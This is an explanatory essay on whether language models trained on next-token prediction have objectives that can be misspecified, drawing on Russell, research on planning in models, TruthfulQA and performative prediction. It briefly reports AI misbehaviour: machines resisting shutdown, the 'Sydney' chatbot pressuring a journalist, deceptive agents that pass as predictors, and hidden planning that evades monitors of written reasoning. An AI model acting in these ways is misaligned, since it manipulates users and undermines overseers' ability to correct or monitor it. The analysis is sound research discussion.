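# Whether next-token predictors have objectives that can be misspecified

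## What it means for a next-token predictor to have an objective

A next-token predictor is a model that, given some text, assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants start out this way. Developers first train them on a huge, fixed collection of writing, scoring them only on how much probability they gave to the words people actually wrote. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long worried about machines that pursue a goal their makers got slightly wrong. They disagree on whether that worry applies to a system trained only to predict text, partly because people use the word "objective" to mean at least three different things.

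### Russell's critique of fixed objectives

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, and so consider a machine more intelligent the better its actions serve its objectives. In the engineering practice that follows, which he calls the "standard model", people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For example, people give a route planner a destination and a penalty for using each road, and it finds the route with the lowest total penalty. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, finds the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

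This works in Go because the rules define winning. Russell objects that outside such games, nobody can write down everything people care about. He compares the result to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a household robot that has to make dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat, because it doesn't understand the cat's sentimental value.

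Leaving something out of an objective can do active harm because a strong optimizer will use up or rearrange anything outside its objective if that helps even slightly with what is inside it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that the program may well understand those problems, but they will not count against its plan if its objective does not include them. He similarly argues that a capable enough machine has reason to prevent its own shutdown under almost any objective, even without a survival instinct, because it can achieve nothing once it is off.

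Russell's usual real-world example is the social media recommender, the software that picks what each user sees next. Companies train it to maximize clicks or time on the platform. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cites theoretical analysis and simulations which suggest that recommenders pursue this goal by gradually changing users so that their choices become easier to predict. He adds that the companies' secrecy prevents the large experiments needed to test this. The example is therefore better evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it has polarized any actual population.

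His proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from human behaviour. His diagnosis is more relevant to next-token predictors. It has three conditions: people supply the objective, the objective stays fixed, and the machine selects actions by how well they achieve it. Language model training clearly meets the first two, but it is less clear whether the third applies.

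### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov began the study of language models in 1913, as Russell recounts in his testimony. The simplest useful kind is based on counts of word pairs, such as how much more often "happy" is followed by "birthday" than by "under". Text from such a model barely resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words can produce fairly grammatical sentences, but they jump from topic to topic. The ChatGPT of early 2023 used about 3,000 preceding words, and its output stayed coherent over whole essays and computer programs.

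Modern models work with tokens rather than words. A token is a short piece of text from a fixed vocabulary: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developers cut their collection of text into tokens and run the model over it. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Averaged over a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, this gives the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss:

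L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The 2023 ChatGPT had 175 billion of them. Training lowers L through a very large number of small changes to θ.

Suppose a text reads "White takes the" and continues with "pawn". Using natural logarithms, a model that gives "pawn" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 at that position. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01, where the model has nearly ruled out the correct token, it is about 4.6. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the sentence is true, taking the pawn is a good move, or a reader would find the text useful.

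Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the document so far is a single exam question, a list of more exam questions is a reasonable continuation, which is one reason companies do not sell base models as assistants.

Post-training turns the base model into a system that answers users. Russell describes the two steps OpenAI used for ChatGPT. For supervised fine-tuning, paid participants held many thousands of conversations in pairs, one playing the user and the other a polite and helpful machine, and the model trained further on the transcripts. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), thousands of people ranked possible answers by accuracy, appropriateness and similar criteria. The system learned a numerical measure of answer quality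 from these rankings, and further training pushed its answers towards higher scores. In RLHF, developers therefore add a score for the model to maximize, in addition to the log loss. According to *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), biased data can skew that learned score.

### Three things called "objective"

The training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises. For a base model, it is the average log loss, which anyone can find in the training code.

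A trained network's learned goal, if it has one, is an outcome that the network acts to bring about. The goal is not written in the code, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or internals. Training a network on a loss does not guarantee that it will pursue low loss, or that it will pursue anything. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists candidates for what a pretrained model might be, ranging from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent that seeks power. *Of Models and Tin Men* suggests that a pretrained model with frozen parameters can still contain internal optimizers whose objectives differ from next-token prediction.

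In an interview for a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell argued that a system could acquire goals by learning to imitate human writing. People write to win office, sell a product or persuade someone to marry them, and he said a system with the same goals would be good at imitating their writing. His example is the Bing chatbot "Sydney", which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife while Roose tried to talk about garden rakes. Russell finds a learned goal the natural explanation, though he grants that there could be others.

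The remaining sense of "objective" is the purpose of the person using the model, which need not be reflected at all in the loss or the network.

An imaginary example shows how the three differ. A chess player wants a strong move for White, so she gives a base model the opening of a commentary on a game between two weak club players, ending with "White now plays". The training objective favoured high probability for whatever actually comes next in such commentaries, and weak players blunder. An accurate base model may therefore put much of its probability on a move that loses a rook, which is a good prediction by the log loss but a bad answer to her request.

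So far the case involves no learned goal. The network may just compute what such commentaries tend to contain. But suppose it had learned, from a great deal of partisan chess writing, a tendency to choose words that lead to a win for White. It would invent a rescue when White's position was hopeless and a real commentary would record a resignation, and it would reach a White win by different routes from different starting points. This tendency would be a learned goal, and it would make the network's predictions less accurate and give the player a false idea of the position.

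We cannot tell from one continuation which of these networks wrote it. "White gives up the rook and wins" could come from an accurate predictor that recognized a famous game, or from the partisan network. White is also trying to win, so text that describes White's play will look purposeful whether or not the network has a goal. Even the partisan network's goal concerns only the course of the text, and having that goal does not imply having one about the world, such as getting readers to bet on White.

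"Misspecified", said of an objective whose best achievement differs from what its designers wanted, means something different in each case:

- The training objective is misspecified if the model with the lowest possible log loss is still not the model the developers wanted. That depends on what they wanted. For a faithful predictor of chess commentary, log loss looks like a sensible choice, and for a chess coach it is the wrong one. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) points to a related mismatch: the loss applies to one token at a time, while nearly all evaluations of language models judge the whole output.
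- Nobody specified a learned goal, so the word has to stretch a little. The goal is misspecified in the sense that achieving it fully would give the developers something they did not want. This could happen even with a faultless training objective, if the network came to pursue something else that went along with low loss on the training text.
- The user's purpose goes wrong in translation. The chess player asked for the continuation of a weak game when she wanted good chess, and a commentary on two grandmasters would have served her better. If her purpose is itself harmful and she conveys it perfectly, that is misuse, and nothing is misspecified from her side.

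The translation can also fail in a more dangerous way. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that accurately forecasts what a set of cameras will show. Someone uses it to plan by always choosing the action whose predicted pictures show the most happy people. The chosen plan may merely make people look happy on camera. Every forecast is correct, but the rule for choosing actions, which a person wrote, contains a faulty objective.

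### Three answers

One answer is that prediction involves no goal about the world, so Russell's critique does not apply to it. Among named writers, the pseudonymous janus comes closest to this view with the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which Hubinger and colleagues accept. As they read it, the thesis holds that people can steer a predictor towards many different targets. For example, a predictor will continue a ruthless champion's games with ruthless chess and a beginner's games with blunders, without having either style as its aim. The thesis is about what a predictor can imitate, so it does not by itself establish that a trained network has no goals of its own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had earlier made the related claim that AI systems will lack destructive drives unless people build them in. Russell responds that such drives follow as subgoals from any objective. Anyone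 who gives the no-goal answer therefore has to explain why accuracy is not an objective of that kind.

A second answer is that accuracy is a fixed objective like any other. Russell counts statisticians, who minimize an expected loss, among those who work within the same general approach as the standard model, and the log loss is a loss of this type. If a predictor's output can influence what happens next (performative prediction), a system that pursued accuracy as a goal might do better by making the world easier to predict. Applying Russell's general claim to the log loss extends his view, and he does not himself draw this conclusion about language models. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he says that developers train them "not to achieve specific objectives but to imitate humans", and he expects them to acquire human-like objectives through the imitation.

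The third answer is that the problem moves from the loss to how people train, condition or use the predictor. Conditioning means asking the predictor what would follow, given that certain text or observations exist. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues defend a version of this answer and divide the problem in two. First, developers must make sure that training produced a real predictor and not, say, a deceptive agent that passes for one. The authors think this is easier for prediction than for other training goals because prediction is such a simple objective. Second, people must ask the predictor for something safe, which the authors think mostly means having it predict humans at work and not what a malign AI would write. They treat the predictor as myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can without regard to later ones. An earlier paper, *Alignment of Language Agents*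 (2021), had already treated the gaming of misspecified objectives as a possible fault in systems that only output text, including pretrained language models.

These answers can each be right about a different system. An ideal base model might have no goals while a product built on it has several. The assistants people use in 2026 are products of this kind. They have been through post-training, and many run inside software that lets them act. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build language models through next-token prediction but denies that this adequately describes the result. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that post-training changes the probabilities the model has learned, and that once a model works in a loop with tools, its next-token predictions amount to choices of action whose results feed into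 later predictions. Hubinger and colleagues are otherwise confident in the predictor picture but unsure whether it is the best one for models that have undergone RLHF.

A finding about base models therefore does not automatically apply to an assistant. Extending it to an assistant requires separate evidence, and probably more of it over time. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons for optimism about current language models have been weakening.

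## What the loss rewards when the text is already written

In pretraining, all the text exists before training starts, and the model's outputs can't change it. This limits what the log loss can reward.

### One step of pretraining

Suppose the collection contains the sentence "If you break a mirror, you get seven years of bad luck". The training program passes all the sentence's tokens through the network at once. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that makes a prediction at every position using only the tokens up to that position. One pass therefore predicts what follows "If", what follows "If you", and so on to the end.

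The program uses the log loss on these predictions to calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to other text.

Suppose that after "you get" the network gave "shards" a probability of 0.6 and "seven" only 0.2. If the next word in the text is "seven", the loss at that position is about 1.6, and the update will raise the probability of "seven". The text itself doesn't change, so at the next position the input is "you get seven", whatever the network predicted, and it has to predict "years". Engineers call this teacher forcing. During pretraining, the network's own predictions never become its input. They do when someone later uses the model to generate text, but ordinary generation doesn't change the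 weights.

### Entropy and divergence

Writers don't all finish the sentence in the same way. Suppose that, across the collection, "If you break a mirror, you get" continues with "seven" 70% of the time and with "shards" the other 30%. Write p for these true frequencies and q for the network's probabilities. The expected loss is the loss for each possible token, weighted by how often the token occurs:

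E[loss] = −Σ p(x) · log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) · log p(x) splits this into two terms:

−Σ p(x) · log q(x) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x) + Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

The term −Σ p(x) · log p(x) is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the continuation is even to someone who knows the exact frequencies. The term with the ratio p/q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

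Here are three possible networks, with all values in nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms:

| Probability for "seven" / "shards" | Expected loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The overconfident network has the highest average loss, even though it favours the more common token, because its loss is large whenever "shards" appears. No network can get an average loss below 0.611.

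The same split holds for whole documents, because the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The expected loss on a document is therefore the entropy of the documents in the collection plus the divergence of the model's distribution over documents from the real one.

### Why a more predictable world earns nothing

Only the divergence depends on the weights. The entropy belongs to the text, and its gradient with respect to the weights is zero.

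If writers used "seven" 90% of the time, the entropy would fall to 0.325 nats, and a perfect predictor's loss would be little more than half what it was. A predictor that could make people write more repetitively could therefore lower its loss. It cannot do this in pretraining, because the text is already written and its word frequencies are fixed. Updating the network after one batch changes its predictions for the next batch, but not the text in that batch.

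*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the contrasting case of a recommender that a company scores on how well it predicts clicks. As in Russell's example, the recommender can gain by making its users more predictable as well as by predicting better. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. By that definition, the incentive to change the data is absent from supervised learning on independent examples from one fixed distribution. Pretraining text does not quite fit that description, since writers copy and answer one another. But the argument only requires the documents to be independent of the model's predictions, not of each other.

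The no-goal answer to Russell's critique has a sound argument behind it, as far as the training objective goes. But the argument shows only that pretraining does not favour weights that would influence the world, not that pretraining weeds them out. Two networks could make identical predictions on every document in the collection, even if one of them would start manipulating its readers on some input that the collection never contains. Their losses would be equal, so the loss would not favour either one. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

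The argument also lapses once developers train on data that the model's own outputs helped to produce, because p then depends on q.

### Whether the loss is myopic across tokens

A narrower version of the worry is that a network might predict one token less well if that made later tokens in the same text easier to predict. This could lower the total loss because training minimizes the average over many positions.

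Midway through a commentary on a difficult chess game, a network might put extra probability on "resigns", since the end of a commentary is easier to predict than twenty more moves. If the network were writing the commentary, this could lead to easier text. In pretraining, the text is already written. The real commentator went on to the next move, so the extra probability on "resigns" increases the loss at that position, and the network still has to predict the twenty moves. The probabilities it outputs at one position enter exactly one term of the loss, so the best output at each position is the true frequency of each possible next token, regardless of what comes later. In this sense, pretraining favours myopic predictions.

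The internal computation is another matter. In a transformer, later positions can read the internal states (long lists of numbers) that the network computed at earlier positions. The loss at the fiftieth token thus depends partly on work the network did at the tenth, and the gradient adjusts that work accordingly. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating the weights at each position as a separate copy. With θᵢ for the copy used at position i and ℓⱼ for the expected loss at position j, the full gradient is

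Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, with j running from i to the end of the text

The terms with j greater than i train the network to compute things at position i that will help it predict later tokens. Since the network can only do a limited amount of computation at each position, this may make its prediction at position i less accurate. These terms don't give the network any influence over which token comes next.

Wu and colleagues asked how much of this preparation takes place. They distinguished "pre-caching", in which the network computes something that doesn't help with the current token because it may help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. To tell the two apart, they trained some networks in the ordinary way and others "myopically", deleting the gradient terms that run from later losses to earlier computation. If the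 myopic networks do almost as well, breadcrumbs are enough to explain most of the ordinary networks' performance.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation helps. The network reads a stream of random numbers x₁, x₂, … and usually only has to repeat the current one. With a small probability, it must instead output sin(10x) summed over the previous ten numbers. This is easy for a network that computed each sine when its number appeared, and hard for one that has to compute all ten at once. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute the sines in advance, even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions and any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Their normalized error in that setting was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic version and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

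The effect was much weaker in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A network that could not use earlier positions at all reached only 5.33, so the myopic network kept most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. To estimate how much such preparation worsened the ordinary network's predictions of the next token, the researchers trained another network that could read the ordinary network's earlier states but used all its own computation for the current token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparation had raised the ordinary network's loss by only about 0.02 nats.

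In the Pythia models, an open family tested at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as size increased. That comparison is rougher because both the ordinary and the myopic runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. All of these were base models, so pretraining alone does produce some preparation for later tokens. They were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range planning.

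### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that improvised would write most of the line before choosing the rhyming word.

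The team looked for features, patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany one recognizable concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line with a different structure, ending in "habit". Intervening at other tokens had no such effect. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of the word "like" halfway through the line, so the model was preparing for its ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word.

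Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether their tools had missed the planning in the rest or the model sometimes writes without planning. They also warn that they chose their case studies from successes, and that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also been through post-training, so the finding does not show that predicting fixed text was enough to produce the planning.

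In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the researchers found no sign of planning. They count a feature as a plan only if it points to a specific later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token from the output. The model met this test on some programming problems. When asked to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma where it could have closed the bracket, because it had planned the "1" that selects the second element. The base version also planned, but less effectively. The researchers conclude that post-training refined a behaviour that pretraining had already produced.

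Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all in both base and post-trained versions. They took the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line to match. That is weak evidence of planning, since altering the network's record of a word will naturally alter what it rhymes with that word. In a better test, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line had been leading up to it. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and in post-trained ones.

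Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. In their main experiments, they used post-trained Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", only the largest model reliably continued with "an", the article "accountant" requires. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready, and the researchers could push the larger models towards a new one, but the words the models wrote before the rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

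Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain part of the disagreement. In the larger models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's internal state at the line break. But when they swapped that state for one from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they had to produce it. So a model may not use the information that a researcher can extract from its internal state. On general text, their attempts to read the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies.

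Together, these studies make it fairly likely that base models plan over short stretches of text and that larger models do so more. The evidence for planning a whole line is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and mixed for the open models. None of the studies covers the largest models of 2026.

### Planning a line and planning for the world

Training on fixed text can produce planning, even though the network cannot affect what comes next, because the poets who wrote some of that text planned their lines. Someone who wants to end a line on "rabbit" will often write "like a" earlier in the line, so a network that guesses the ending early will predict the middle better. Working out likely rhymes at the line break therefore lowers the loss on couplets that people have already written. When the model later writes a couplet itself, the same computation steers its words.

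Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing keeps the pressure to plan weak. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" incurs a little extra loss at "an", but the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can predict "accountant" from there. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, where a badly chosen word stays in the text and the model has to continue from it.

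A plan for a rhyme concerns which words appear in a line, while a plan for the world would concern what happens after someone reads them. Pretraining could directly reward the second kind of plan only if the network's output reached a reader and changed something in a way that lowered the loss. But nobody reads the output during pretraining, and the existing text and the network's probabilities already determine the loss. A base model predicting a swindler's letter may well prepare for the request for money several sentences ahead, because real letters of this kind do, but whether any reader sends the money does not affect its loss.

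The distinction is about what training rewards, and it is less reassuring about what a model can do. A model that can choose words to lead to a distant ending could use that ability for other goals if later training supplied them. Hanna and Ameisen treat hidden planning as a safety concern because a model that plans without writing its plan down could work towards a secret goal without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in the models they tested, but recommend watching for it as models grow.

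### Likely text and true statements

Pretraining on fixed text can still have a misspecified objective in a more ordinary way. In the mirror example, a perfect predictor gives "seven" a probability of 0.7. Its divergence is zero, so further training cannot improve its predictions. But breaking a mirror does not bring seven years of bad luck, so if the developers wanted a model that makes true statements, they did not want this one, even though it has the lowest possible loss.

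*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) built a test around this mismatch. It calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the answer has high likelihood on the text the model learned from. The paper contrasts this with an arithmetic error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. In the loss, such errors count as divergence, and a better predictor should make fewer of them. But it may produce more imitative falsehoods, which can remain even when the divergence is zero.

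The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 output that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest output that you get seven years of bad luck. To test whether the wording of the questions was causing the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues also used questions that had the same form but did not involve common misconceptions.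 Larger models did better on those, which supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

The 58% comes from questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out false answers, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-3 errs on questions in general. They got 437 of these questions by writing a larger set and discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The figure also depends on the prompt, since a medical reference book continues differently from a collection of proverbs. The prompts they tried changed how often GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but had no significant effect on how often its answers were both true and informative.

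These scores come from models that are now five years old, so they are little guide to how often a 2026 assistant repeats a superstition. Likewise, the finding that larger models are less truthful covers those model families and those questions, and is not a general law of scaling. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems, including some that had received further training or could search the web. These did better but still fell well short of the human participant.

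The mismatch follows from the log loss, regardless of the scores. It will persist in base models as long as developers pretrain on text in which people assert false things, unless they change the data, for instance by labeling claims separately from facts. Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning with objectives other than imitation was more promising than larger models. Companies have since done this with RLHF, which makes the target partly what human raters judge to be accurate. Those judgments are closer to the truth than popular belief is, but raters make mistakes too. Even the human participant in the TruthfulQA study, with a suggested two minutes per question, gave answers that Lin and colleagues marked as false 6% of the time.

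## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A prediction can change what its readers do, though it cannot change text that people have already written. If a newspaper prints a model's forecast that a bank will fail, some readers will withdraw their money, which makes the bank more likely to fail. This forecast is self-fulfilling. A self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers then fill it. Both are cases of performative prediction. They complicate the idea of a merely accurate predictor, because the facts it has to match depend partly on what it predicts.

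### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts, he reasoned that an economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcomes and so invalidated the forecast. He thought the same difficulty affected all predictions about society, but not predictions of natural events.

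Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices, and one by Herbert Simon about elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (the underdog effect). All three accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but argued that it could still be correct if the forecaster found one that equals the outcome it will cause.

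Let ŷ be the published forecast of an outcome measured as a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows publication. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, meaning that ŷ is a fixed point of R.

If outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, meaning that they never jump when the forecast changes slightly, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces. A graph of R shows why, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must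 meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result.

An accurate forecast can exist even when a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Suppose drivers leaving a stadium can take a main road or a country road, and fewer take the country road when they expect it to be more crowded. If the forecast share of drivers taking the country road is ŷ, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 80% leads to 40%, and a forecast of 20% leads to 70%, but a forecast of about 53% is accurate.

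The argument counters Morgenstern's claim that publication necessarily spoils a forecast. It does not help a forecaster who doesn't know R find the right number. There may also be several fixed points, and some may be outcomes nobody wants.

### Models that change their own data

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning and named it performative prediction. Their theory concerns a model that makes separate predictions about many people, where each prediction may affect the person it is about. Morgenstern had considered a single authoritative forecast of the whole economy.

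*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the bank charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, the extra payments make default more likely. Customers may also change their payment habits to get a better score, which weakens the correlations the model relied on. With a different model, the bank would have seen different customers and different defaults.

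Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and his co-authors replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The basic version assumes that deploying the same model leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. This is a simplification, since people may remember an earlier panic.

Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on data from D. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

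PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are now two ways for a model to be the best:

- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). Anyone who collects data while θ is in use and fits a new model to them will find no improvement.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is scored on the data that it would itself produce.

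Stability and optimality coincide on fixed data, but in general a model can have either property without the other. Stability is much easier to check, because the necessary data already exist. Certifying that a model is optimal requires knowing how the population would respond to every alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to replace it, even when a different model would have done better on the data that model would have produced.

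They also split the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the replacement fits present conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term measures how much harder or easier prediction becomes once the replacement has changed the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this term "steering". In pretraining, the bracketed term is always zero because the text is fixed. Once people respond to the predictions, steering can lower the loss.

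### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the idealized version, they deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit the best model to those data and deploy that one:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

Each round treats the latest data as fixed and ignores the effect the new model will have. If the process stops changing the model, the model is performatively stable.

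Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if ε < γ/β. The constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. The distance between two distributions here is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
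- β limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss. If a data point moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most β times that distance.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. When γ is large, the loss forms a steep bowl around its lowest point, so a given change in the data moves that point only a little.

Together they imply that changing the deployed model by one unit changes the next round's best model by at most εβ/γ units. If this ratio is below 1, the gap to the stable model θ_PS shrinks by at least that factor every round:

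‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

If the loss in the stadium example is half the squared difference between the forecast and the actual share, then β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5. Starting from 80%, the successive forecasts are 80%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, so the error halves each time as the forecasts approach 53%. If the drivers instead respond more strongly, so that the actual share is 1 − ŷ, then ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Retraining from 80% makes the forecasts alternate between 20% and 80% indefinitely, although a forecast of 50% would have been correct.

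Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. One assumption is that the loss forms a single steep bowl in the model's weights, which is not true of neural networks. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that repeatedly retraining a neural network, such as a language model, will converge, whether the new data are loan records or text that the network wrote itself.

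### The bank run

A response can be continuous and still have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability is

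f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero and f(p) equals p, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% matches the actual risk. Between 10% and 60% the actual risk is lower than the forecast, and between 60% and 90% it is higher.

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, counts how many suffer runs after each round of forecasts, and retrains on the result. Under the log loss, the best forecast for a set of banks of which 47.6% failed is 47.6%, so each retraining simply replaces p with f(p). Working this out from two different starting points gives:

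| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The first newspaper's forecast ends up at 10% and the second's at 90%, even though both apply the same procedure to the same public. In both cases the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency widens a little at first, then closes as the forecast nears its fixed point.

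The 60% forecast also meets the definition of performatively stable, but in practice retraining won't stay there. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small error by the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so errors there shrink. At 60% it is 1.225, so a newspaper that starts at 59% drifts down to the safe outcome and one that starts at 61% drifts up to the disastrous one. If the slope were below 1 everywhere, f could have only one fixed point.

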